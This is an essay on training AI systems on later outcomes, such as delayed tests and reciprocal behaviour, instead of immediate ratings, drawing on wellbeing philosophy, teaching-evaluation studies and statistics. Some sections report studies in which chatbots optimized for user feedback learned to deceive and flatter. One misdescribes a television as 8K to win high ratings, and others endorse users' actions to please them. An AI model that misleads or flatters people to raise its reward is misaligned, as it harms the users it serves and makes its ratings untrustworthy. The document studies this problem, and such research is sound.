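# Using Later Outcomes Instead of Human Ratings to Tell Real Friendship and Knowledge from Counterfeits

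## Goods, counterfeits and the proposal to judge by outcomes

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human ratings. People judge the system's responses during a conversation or soon after it, and training makes the kind of response they liked more common. This works tolerably well when a person can see at once whether a response is good. It works less well when the system is meant to promote something like friendship or knowledge, because people can be sure that they learned something from a lesson, or made a friend through a month of warm messages, and be wrong. One remedy is to check later outcomes, such as whether a pupil still knows the material after some weeks or whether the friend behaves like one when there is nothing to gain. The hope is that these outcomes distinguish real friendship and knowledge from imitations more reliably than ratings do, and that developers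 could train a system on them.

### Goods that are more than pleasant

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists identify wellbeing with the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists identify it with getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think some things make a person's life better even if that person neither wants nor enjoys them. The entry gives friendship and knowledge as examples. The term "objective list" comes from Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge and the development of one's abilities, and the matching list of bads includes being betrayed, manipulated and deceived. So a system that gives someone a fake friend may be adding a bad as well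 as failing to supply a good.

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker defends a list of five goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. To test a candidate, Hooker imagines two lives for the same person, as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. If the life with more is no better for the person, the candidate doesn't belong on the list. If it is better, another good might explain the difference, since extra knowledge, for example, might bring extra pleasure. Hooker answers that important knowledge sometimes spoils pleasure and damages friendships, so we can imagine a life with more knowledge but no more of the other goods, and that life still seems better.

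The best-known argument that something beyond feeling matters is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users, for life, whatever experiences they think most worth having, with no hint that these are artificial. Fletcher, in *Objective list theories*, points out that an objective-list theorist can easily say that life outside the machine is better because it contains achievement and friendship, which life on the machine lacks. A more ordinary case, which Hawkins (2015) lists among the standard ones in *Well-Being*, is the man whose supposed friends secretly despise him. If asked, he would say his friendships are going very well.

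A committed hedonist can say that if the man never finds out and his days feel the same, he is no worse off, so a perfect counterfeit is as good as the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against treating the experience machine as a quick refutation of that position. But one can worry about counterfeits without accepting an objective list theory of well-being. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires about it are fulfilled, so someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off for being deceived, even if they never find out.

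Philosophers also disagree over whether a person has to enjoy or want a good to benefit from it, which affects what any later measurement could show. Parfit suggested a composite view, on which knowledge or love is worth little or nothing to someone who takes no pleasure in it. Hooker disagrees, and describes a woman who for years resents a relationship she never chose, then comes to see it as one of the most significant things in her life. Hooker thinks the relationship added to her wellbeing all along, and would have done so even if she had never changed her mind. A questionnaire given during the years of resentment would have recorded her unhappiness with the relationship but missed this benefit.

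### How an optimizer comes to supply fakes

Suppose developers give a system a list of goods like Hooker's and train it to get people more of them. They need to score how well it does, and training will favour whatever raises the score most easily. Counterfeits, which resemble a good but lack what makes it worth having, tend to be easier to provide than the good itself.

Memorised trivia is the obvious counterfeit of knowledge. Hooker, following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, ranks broad explanatory knowledge above narrow, shallow knowledge, such as the batting averages of a team's middle-ranking players in one month thirty-three years ago. A tutor whose score went up with every fact a pupil learned could drill the pupil in thousands of these, yet the pupil really would know them. Ryan (2014), in *The value of knowledge*, argues against the view that even knowledge of pointless truths has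 some value for its own sake, using a case in which the knowledge takes almost no effort to get. If Ryan is right, trivia can be genuine knowledge and still be a counterfeit of the good that belongs on the list.

The counterfeit of friendship is flattery. Plutarch's ancient essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (translated 1927), compares the flatterer to counterfeit gold, which imitates only the metal's shine. The flatterer is always cheerful and never crosses anyone, but neither pleasantness nor praise gives him away, because real friends are also pleasant and praise what deserves it. He often does more favours and courtesies than a friend does, so someone who counted friendly acts might well mistake him for the friend.

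Companion chatbots, programs that people talk to for company, raise the same difficulty. Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies wellbeing, argues in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that ideal friendship requires people to care about each other for their own sake, and that chatbots, at least for now, cannot care. She grants that they can be fun and give useful advice. The worry is that such agreeable company will draw people away from other humans, who are more difficult to get along with.

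Suppose an AI tutor spends an hour teaching a pupil why there are seasons, and at the end she correctly says it is because the Earth's axis is tilted. She may understand how the tilt causes the seasons, in which case she could work out that July is winter in Chile, or she may have only memorized a sentence. Or suppose a woman has recently moved to a new city, and an acquaintance there writes to her most days, remembers what she said last week and admires her work. The acquaintance may be becoming a friend, or may just want an introduction to her employer. If the acquaintance is a chatbot, the argument about what friendship requires also applies. The pupil and the newcomer are both delighted, and neither can yet see anything that distinguishes the genuine case from the counterfeit.

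### From a rating to a reward

Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on training with human feedback, explains why developers turn to ratings at all. There is a right answer to who the president of the United States is. There is no such answer to which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and nobody can write down a formula that would score them, so developers ask people. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Applied to the tutor, it would go roughly like this:

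1. The tutor produces two explanations of the seasons, and a rater says which one is better.
2. The developers file the preferred explanation as an example of good teaching. That verdict is the label. All the rater reported was a preference; the step from "preferred" to "good teaching" is the developers' own.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from a large number of these comparisons to give any explanation a number. In the usual version, the gap between two numbers sets the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the higher one: no gap means even odds, and a gap of one means about 73 per cent.
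4. Training adjusts the tutor so that its explanations earn higher numbers. The number is the reward.

Nobody in this process has checked whether a pupil learned anything. Lambert's own complaint is that the third step at best reduces preferences with many dimensions to a single number, and that it treats preferences as fixed when they drift, even during one long rating session.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows that a rating can have little to do with what is good for the user. In its experiments, a language model played the users of a therapy chatbot and scored the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the researchers told the model that some users would like the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend, and that others would like it to tell them not to. The chatbot could therefore earn the same score for giving these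 users opposite advice. Real raters also make mistakes, and there is a good deal of evidence on how.

### Waiting for the result

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval at the next turn. Follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation would serve first to evaluate the system and then, once researchers had validated them, to train it. Tasks such as coding and summarising would keep ordinary preference training. The intended outcomes include better relationships, more accurate beliefs and less regret, so the idea extends fairly easily to friendship and knowledge.

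Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and, on any one evening, not wrong. Over several weeks, repeating it can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation, and rating each reply separately will not detect this. Comparing whole conversations by how they turned out would detect it, but takes the most resources of the options the researchers describe. It would take fewer resources to use a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and fewer still to score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. These alternatives keep some of the original problem, because a predicted outcome is a guess about the future, much as a rating is, and somebody still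 has to check it against real outcomes.

*RLHS* (2025) describes a halfway version in which people still rate a response, but only after seeing information about its consequences. The full proposal replaces the rating with an outcome marker, which is a later, measurable result that developers take as evidence that the good was present.

Three candidate outcomes get most of the attention. Tested retention is what a learner can still do without help on a delayed test. Reciprocal behavior is attention, help and disclosure that go both ways between two people over time. Wellbeing measures are standard questionnaires or repeated reports about how a person's life or mood is going. Anderson and colleagues suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, whose initials stand for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The developers would test the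 pupil in three weeks' time. They would look at whether the newcomer's acquaintance also confides in her and asks for her help, and whether the messages continue after the introduction has been made.

Waiting for an outcome can mean learning the truth too late. Plutarch thought it cruel to discover who one's friends are at the moment of needing them, when a false friend can no longer be exchanged for a true one, and he advised people to test a friend beforehand, as they would a coin. His own test, which doesn't require a crisis, is to see how the person treats one's other friends. A true friend is glad of them, but a flatterer keeps them away, and Plutarch compares him to a painter who had painted cocks badly and had his servant chase real ones as far as possible from the canvas. How the person treats these friends is also an outcome, but one with a shorter horizon, meaning less time between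 an interaction and the measurement of its result.

### The thermometer and the fever

An outcome marker is evidence of a good, while a constituent is part of the good itself. In a fever, for example, the raised body temperature is a constituent and a thermometer reading of 39 °C is a marker. The reading is good evidence of a fever, but a child who wants a day off school can produce the same reading by holding the thermometer against a radiator. The pupil's score in three weeks is likewise a marker, whereas her grasp of how the tilt produces the seasons is part of what the developers wanted.

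Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, makes a similar distinction for government statistics between things that constitute wellbeing, things that produce it and things that merely indicate it. (Taylor uses "markers" more broadly, for all three.) Suppose that people who smile a lot score well on various measures of wellbeing, but that smiling does nothing to improve their lives. A survey could sensibly count smiles, but a government that handed out medication that made people smile would not increase wellbeing. The proposal faces the same problem because a training reward is always a target. An indicator that works well in a survey can fail once a system is trained to increase it, a hazard economists call Goodhart's law.

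People disagree about which things are constituents. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, reject the common view that friends must feel love or care for each other. They imagine two people, one very emotional and the other not, who wish a third person equally well, and argue that the difference in feeling doesn't affect the friendship. In their view, what matters is mutual positive intentions and mostly rewarding interactions, and feelings are only a sign of these. They conclude that real friendships with AI are already possible. Tiberius would deny that such a relationship is an ideal friendship, and more data on how it went would not settle the disagreement, because both sides could agree on all of the data.

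Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, uses "pseudo-friendship" for relationships in which a person tries to exercise the capacity for mutual care with a language model, which can neither care nor receive care for its own sake. The attempt has to fail, and Helton holds that thwarting so central a capacity is bad in itself, whatever its consequences. Pseudo-science similarly thwarts people who sincerely seek knowledge, because its tools are defective. Helton accepts that a pseudo-friendship might relieve an isolated person's loneliness, and might even be worth having on balance. A later measure of wellbeing could therefore show only improvement even though the person's capacity for friendship was being thwarted throughout. One reader of the essay replied that a person who knows what the chatbot is and uses it for comfort anyway is no more thwarted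 than someone who chooses to tie their own legs together. A follow-up questionnaire could not settle this disagreement, because the answers would be the same whoever is right.

Each candidate marker therefore raises two questions. Can a system or a person game it, intentionally or not, by raising the marker without raising the good? When nobody is gaming it, does it capture what makes the good valuable, or only something that usually accompanies the good?

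## What raters get wrong, and what a later result adds

Outcomes take longer to collect than ratings and cost more, so developers have little reason to use them unless raters make systematic mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm, because a developer with enough raters can average them out. But if people reliably prefer the worse lesson or the worse advice, collecting more ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong label. Some of the best evidence on whether this happens comes from universities, which routinely ask students to rate their teachers and sometimes also have a fair test of what the students learned.

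### Learning more and feeling it less

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared students' sense of how much they had learned with their test scores in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split the students into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved example problems. The other group tried the same problems in small teams before seeing the same solutions. In the second class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Everyone received the same handouts, each instructor taught once in each style, and the person who wrote the tests had not seen the teaching materials. At the end of each class, the 149 students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took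 a twelve-question test.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active classes than after the lectures, roughly the distance from the middle of a class to the 68th percentile. But they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They preferred the lectures and wanted all their physics classes taught that way, so training a tutor on their ratings would have taught it to lecture.

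Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of the mistake to fluency, meaning how easy the material feels to take in. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively rated their own learning about half a standard deviation higher. Once the researchers controlled for this opinion of the instructor, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. In interviews, students took effective teaching to mean clear and uninterrupted teaching, and 15 of the 17 interviewed found the active classes disjointed. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because students who feel that a class went well may call the instructor effective for that reason. But the researchers also cite a laboratory experiment that varied only the delivery of a five-minute video. People who watched a halting lecturer expected to remember less than people who watched a fluent one, but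 they remembered just as much.

The Harvard students took their tests within minutes of the class, so the experiment shows that a test can correct a rating, but not whether the test needs to come weeks later. A developer could catch some counterfeit knowledge the same day by asking a pupil who has just learned about the seasons whether July is a winter month in Chile.

### The exam and the next course

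A later result can change the verdict again. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy is an unusually good place to study teaching because it assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. Even humanities majors have to take the later engineering courses that depend on calculus. Each calculus professor marks one exam question for the whole year group, so a lenient marker can't favour his own students.

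Carrell and West measured each introductory calculus professor by students' evaluations, by the students' results in the calculus course, and by their results in later courses that required calculus. They adjusted both sets of results for the students' backgrounds so that the measures reflected the professor's contribution. Professors who raised results in their own course tended to get better evaluations (a rank correlation of 0.36), while those who raised results in the later courses tended to get worse ones (−0.31). The pattern was the same when the evaluation form asked students how much they had learned. The professor who ranked last on results in later courses ranked sixth on evaluations and seventh on results in the calculus course.

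A professor's effect on the first exam probably predicts very little about their effect later on. The rank correlation between the two was −0.68, but that figure probably overstates the negative relationship. The variances and covariance that Carrell and West estimate imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which they could not distinguish from zero. Both effects are also modest, since a professor one standard deviation above average raised students' results by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation on either measure.

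To see how the two can come apart, split a professor's effect on later courses into two parts:

$$\text{later effect} = \rho \times \text{effect on the first course} + \varphi$$

Here ρ is the share of the first course's gain that lasts, and φ is whatever the professor taught that the first exam did not measure. Carrell and West estimate ρ at −0.14, again not reliably different from zero. Almost everything these professors contributed to later courses was therefore in φ, which neither the exam scores nor the students' evaluations reflected.

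Carrell and West can only speculate about what φ consists of. All the professors see the exam in advance. The less experienced ones, whose students did better at first and worse later, may teach more closely to it, while more experienced professors may teach more broadly and leave students with a deeper understanding. A less flattering possibility is that students who did badly in calculus worked harder afterwards to repair their grades. In that case, judging professors by later results would credit them for teaching badly, so later outcomes can also be misleading.

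*Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (2016), a review of research on college teaching, suggests that the better teachers may have introduced "desirable difficulties". Mixing several types of problem on a worksheet, for example, lowers students' scores on it but raises their scores on a later test. Students tend to think such methods are counterproductive because they can see themselves doing worse. But the review points out that a badly organised lecture is also hard work, and is unlikely to teach anyone more.

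Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found much the same at Bocconi University in Italy, where students also had randomly assigned teachers. The teachers who most improved students' performance in later courses got lower evaluations. The differences were larger at Bocconi, where they estimated the gap in later performance between students of the best and worst teachers at about 43 per cent of a standard deviation. They also found that evaluations changed with the weather. Their explanation is that students rate the experience they had, so the ratings may be accurate about that experience without measuring learning.

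Other studies are less dramatic. In an earlier version of their paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West described evaluations only as "poor predictors" of later achievement. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, by Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, also studied randomly assigned instructors, and found that those who raised scores on a common final exam also raised performance in the next course, while students of instructors who gave easy grades did worse later. An early exam can evidently be a good guide to later performance. Perhaps the studies differ because of how far teachers could prepare students for the particular questions.

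It is also not obvious that measurement should stop at the next course. Braga and colleagues, in *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*, linked the Bocconi records to tax data and found that teachers' effects on grades and on earnings were only mildly correlated. The choice of when to measure therefore partly determines which teachers count as good. Measuring later is not automatically better, since few people would say that earnings are what makes knowledge worth having.

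### A rating contains a forecast

*RLHS*, which proposed asking people for ratings after they have seen some consequences, also gives a general explanation of why immediate ratings fail. In one of its examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Set A costs $1,860 and set C costs $1,438, and both are 8K. Set B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. The chatbot has this information and the customer doesn't. A customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation hasn't used the television yet, so the rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and that expectation comes mostly from the chatbot.

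In simplified notation, let s be the facts (which sets are 8K) and z the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well off the customer ends up, given the facts and given what a person in that state of mind goes on to buy. The foresight value F and the hindsight value H are then

$$F(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad H(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

F and H are both averages of U over possible facts. F weights the possibilities by b(z), the customer's own beliefs, and H weights them by P, an estimate of the facts that does not depend on the conversation. The chatbot's replies affect z, and so they affect both F and H through what the customer buys. They also affect F by changing the beliefs the customer uses to judge the purchase. A system rewarded for F can therefore raise its reward by making people more optimistic, even if nothing turns out better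 for them.

The researchers gave a customer a utility of 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If B is not 8K, buying C therefore scores 1 and buying A scores 0.77. Suppose the chatbot nevertheless describes B as 8K, and the customer is 95 per cent sure that this is true. The customer expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, rates the chatbot highly, then buys B and gets −1. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback did recommend B as the cheapest 8K set, and the customer bought it. The one trained with hindsight recommended C.

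Over the whole test, one model trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, so its customers would have been better off buying nothing. When the same model was trained on ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18.

A larger language model played these customers, simulated what happened after the purchase and supplied the ratings. The researchers compared it with human participants in only ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority preference in all of them. The outcome was also easy to simulate, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. It would be much harder to simulate whether the newcomer's acquaintance will still be writing to her next year.

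In a separate experiment, 200 real people shopped for an imaginary purchase with a chatbot trained on either immediate feedback or hindsight. At the end of the conversation, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the immediate-feedback chatbot but hardly changed for the hindsight chatbot, at 3.71. Buyers regretted 64 per cent of purchases made with the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23 per cent of those made with the hindsight chatbot.

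Hindsight can also miss failures. In one case the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and the racks adjusted as promised. Someone who sees only the result of their own choice can't know that they overpaid by $180.

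*RLHS* also proves that hindsight improves as the horizon lengthens. If each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, then stopping after N steps can distort a comparison between two systems by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where the r terms are the best and worst possible results in a single step. With γ at 0.9 and results between 0 and 1, the largest possible error is about 3.1 after ten steps, out of a possible total of 10, and about 0.05 after fifty. The guarantee is therefore only worth much at long horizons. Nothing in it rules out what happened at the Air Force Academy, where the first result to arrive pointed to the wrong professors.

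### Advice that people like

A person who asks for advice about a quarrel is in much the same position as the television buyer, because the advice affects how they see the quarrel and so how good the advice seems. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattering advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from an online forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

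In all three experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. Flattery also left them more convinced that they were right and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been flattered. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

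These experiments seem to establish firmly that ratings favour flattery, but the harm to friendship is less certain. The forum's verdict gives some independent reason to think an apology was due in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also lacked a neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The researchers asked about intentions immediately afterwards, so it is unknown how many participants later made up with the other person. People can also be wrong about who their friends are, and better advice about quarrels would not correct that.

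### Better raters

A defender of ratings can reply that these raters were badly placed to judge, because they were beginners, had a stake in the answer, or gave their rating before anything had happened. There is also evidence that ordinary student ratings follow learning to some extent. Beleche, Fairris and Marks (2012), in *Do course evaluations truly reflect student learning?*, matched individual students' evaluations with their results on a common, centrally graded test. After allowing for what the students knew beforehand, they found a small but robust positive association.

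Estimates of the correlation between student ratings and learning vary. Cohen's 1981 meta-analysis, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, covered 68 courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between an instructor's overall rating and students' achievement, which would mean ratings account for about 18 per cent of the variation in achievement. A later meta-analysis cited in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* found 0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero, and Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. Even Cohen's figure is consistent with the Air Force results, because it compares ratings with achievement in the same course, where Carrell and West also found a positive relationship.

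Better-informed raters seem to judge better. Cohen found higher correlations when students already knew their final grades, although students with good grades may have been rewarding the teacher for them. At Harvard, the students who knew more physics beforehand were better at judging what they had learned. Deslauriers and colleagues also gave a class a 20-minute presentation on why fluent lectures can mislead, and by the end of the semester over 65 per cent of the students said their opinion of active learning had improved. But the presentation had told them which method worked, so their answers may show only that they believed it. The review of teacher ratings recommends keeping them as long as teachers aren't judged on ratings alone, which leaves open how to combine them with outcomes.

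How well better raters can replace waiting for a later result depends on whether the evidence exists yet. A good physics teacher could question the pupil for five minutes and have a fair idea of whether she understands the seasons, because she already either understands them or doesn't. If the newcomer showed her messages to the best judge of character she knows, he might notice that the acquaintance never confides in her, but he would still have to guess what the acquaintance will do after the introduction.

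## What an outcome needs before it can serve as a label

Suppose the developers wait. After three weeks the pupil gets most of a test on the seasons right without help, and months after the introduction the newcomer's acquaintance still writes to her. These outcomes aren't enough to justify marking both cases "genuine" and training on them, because the pupil's class may have covered the seasons in the meantime, and the acquaintance may now want a second introduction. Doctors and economists have worked on similar problems for decades, because they often have to choose a treatment or a policy before the result they care about has arrived.

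### Going with the good

An outcome can serve as a label only if people with real friendship or knowledge usually show it and people with a counterfeit usually don't. This has to hold across varied cases, including kinds the developers have not yet checked. For example, a test that separates understanding from memorizing among ten-year-olds in a classroom may not do so among adults who learned from a chatbot.

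*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes how health agencies grade evidence that an early measure can stand in for a later result. The weakest evidence is a plausible biological explanation for the link. Better evidence is that patients who do well on the measure also tend to do well later. The best evidence is that, across many randomized trials, the treatments that improve the measure most also improve the later result most.

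Two things can be correlated across people even if raising one does not raise the other, as in the earlier example of smiling and wellbeing. Close friends may write to each other often, but an app that prompted everyone to write more could double the number of messages without bringing anyone closer. To test whether more messages bring people closer, researchers would have to compare several apps that raised the number of messages by different amounts, and see whether closeness rose more where messaging did.

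Even good evidence that an early measure predicts a later outcome may not carry over to a new treatment. Taylor and colleagues note that a fall in LDL cholesterol is a valid guide to cardiovascular deaths for statins, but seems less reliable for fibrates, another class of drugs that alter blood fats. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms and four universities generally agreed that an early measure predicts well only among experiments of the same kind. A measure that works for changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to how a site ranks its content. By the same reasoning, a delayed test that has worked well for judging human teachers needs checking again before anyone uses it to judge an AI tutor.

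### Compared with what?

The pupil's good score shows that she knows something about the seasons. To credit the tutor, the developers also need to know how she would have scored without it. Statisticians write Y(1) for her score with the tutor and Y(0) for her score without it. The tutor's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both scores.

A randomized trial avoids this problem by estimating the average effect instead of the effect on each pupil. If chance decides which pupils get the tutor, the two groups are alike on average, so the difference between their average scores estimates the average effect. Comparing pupils who chose to use the tutor with pupils who didn't is much riskier, since keen pupils are more likely to use it and would have learned more anyway. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the internet radio company Pandora, in which researchers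 tried to recover the known effect of advertising from non-experimental data. Several sophisticated methods produced biased estimates, some with the wrong sign.

A developer deciding whether to release a tutor needs to know its average effect, but that average doesn't supply a label for each case. Suppose 70 out of 100 pupils with the tutor pass the delayed test, against 60 out of 100 without it, and the groups are otherwise identical. The average effect is 10 percentage points. The tutor may have turned 10 failures into passes and harmed nobody, or it may have turned 40 failures into passes and 30 passes into failures, perhaps because it suits some pupils and confuses others. If the developers label all 70 passes "good teaching", between 30 and 60 of those labels credit the tutor with a pass that would have happened anyway, and the developers can't tell from the trial which ones.

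So a label can correctly identify a good but attribute it to the wrong source. Developers don't need the comparison to tell whether a pupil has knowledge or an imitation of it, but they do need it if they use the label to reward the tutor.

### Credit for a single message

Training can tolerate a surprising number of wrong labels. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the system tries out varied responses, and each becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If chance partly determines which explanation of the seasons a pupil gets, then the pupils who also covered the topic at school will be spread over all the explanations. Their extra marks raise every explanation's average reward about equally, and an explanation that really helps will still come out ahead. Training on outcomes is in this respect a very large randomized experiment, and labels that are wrong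 at random slow it down without pointing it in the wrong direction. (Labels that are wrong in a consistent direction are much worse, because the system can learn to exploit them.)

The slowing can be severe, though, when one result follows many actions. Suppose a chatbot sends the newcomer one message a day for thirty days to coach her on making friends, and she scores as less lonely on a questionnaire at the end. The message on day 4, which suggested that she ask the acquaintance for help with something, may have done all the good, and the message on day 19 may have done some harm. Working out how much each action contributed to a later result is called the credit-assignment problem. A simple solution is to give all thirty messages the same reward, but this also rewards any harmful message, and correcting that mistake takes a great many other conversations.

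### How many people it takes

A standard formula gives a sense of how many. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it if it is real (80 per cent power), and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it isn't. With one measurement per person, the number of people in each group is

$$m = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

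where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent and 0.84 from the 80 per cent. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations therefore takes about 1,570 people per group, and one of 0.27 takes about 215. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

Measuring each person several times helps, because a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess matters less to an average. *A research proposal testing a new model of ambulation activity*, a plan for a study of walking among people with dementia, gives the version of the formula for k measurements with a correlation of ρ between them. It multiplies m by

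$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

Averaging three measurements that have a correlation of 0.5 with one another cuts the required number by a third. If the correlation is 0.8, the cut is only 13 per cent, since the second and third measurements mostly repeat the first. With a correlation of ρ, the required number can't fall below ρ times the number needed with a single measurement, however many measurements are averaged. Averaging also suits mood better than knowledge, because testing a pupil three times gives her practice.

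Dropout, by contrast, raises the number of participants a study has to recruit. If a quarter will leave before the end, the researchers have to divide the number they need by 0.75. The table makes this adjustment for four effect sizes. The smallest and largest are those described earlier for a better-than-average Air Force Academy professor and for active teaching at Harvard.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group, one measurement | Three measurements, correlation 0.5 | One measurement, 25% dropout |
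|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 4,190 | 8,370 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,050 | 2,090 |
| 0.27 | 215 | 144 | 287 |
| 0.46 | 74 | 49 | 99 |

*The EARN-Health Trial*, the protocol for a trial of whether a savings programme improves the health of low-income Americans, shows both adjustments. The researchers planned three surveys per person, assumed a correlation of 0.5, and calculated that they needed 526 people in total to detect a small effect (0.2 standard deviations). They raised the target to 700 to allow for 25 per cent dropout.

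If people who became lonelier stop answering a chatbot company's questionnaires, the remaining answers will look good even if the company recruits more people to make up the numbers. If one version of the chatbot drives away more of these people than the other, the groups being compared are no longer similar.

A company with millions of users can easily find 1,570 people per group, so it can compare two whole tutors. Measuring the effect of a single message is much harder. If a total effect of 0.27 standard deviations were spread evenly over thirty messages, each would contribute 0.009, and detecting one message's effect would take about 194,000 people per group. An effect one-thirtieth of the size takes 900 times as many people to detect. The calculation shows why developers are reluctant to reward single replies based on an outcome that arrives a month later. It doesn't predict how much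 data training would need, because training can pool similar messages and doesn't have to establish each one's effect separately.

### When to measure

A developer who waits longer gets a result that matters more, but has less chance to use it. If a result takes two years, the company may well have replaced the model by the time the result arrives. Sigerson and colleagues say online experiments typically last between three days and three months, even though the platforms care about results over quarters or years.

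How much experimenters lose by stopping an experiment early depends on what they changed. Most of the workshop's participants thought effects were rarely positive in the short run and negative in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. But the size of an effect often changes. On social media, a change to how a site ranks content can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

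The exceptions are more relevant to counterfeits. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking shown to a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the opposite and demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken the comparison group's. In both cases, the lower-quality ranking looked better at first, so a reassuring average over all experiments is weak evidence about a system that might be supplying imitations. The average may also be unrepresentative, because companies usually end experiments early when the results look very good or very bad, and there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

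### Early substitutes for late results

Medical researchers often avoid the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measure that replaces how patients feel, function or survive, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates are the main outcome in 20 to 78 per cent of trials, depending on the field and the definition, according to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*.

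The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for such substitutes in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once we know how a patient did on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received should tell us nothing more about the true outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome, the condition is

$$W \perp Y \mid S$$

which means that W and Y are independent given S. For the tutor, S might be a quiz at the end of the lesson and Y the pupil's understanding a year later. The condition would require that two pupils with the same quiz score do equally well a year later, on average, whichever tutor taught them. If one tutor explained the tilt of the Earth's axis and the other drilled the answers to the quiz, they probably won't.

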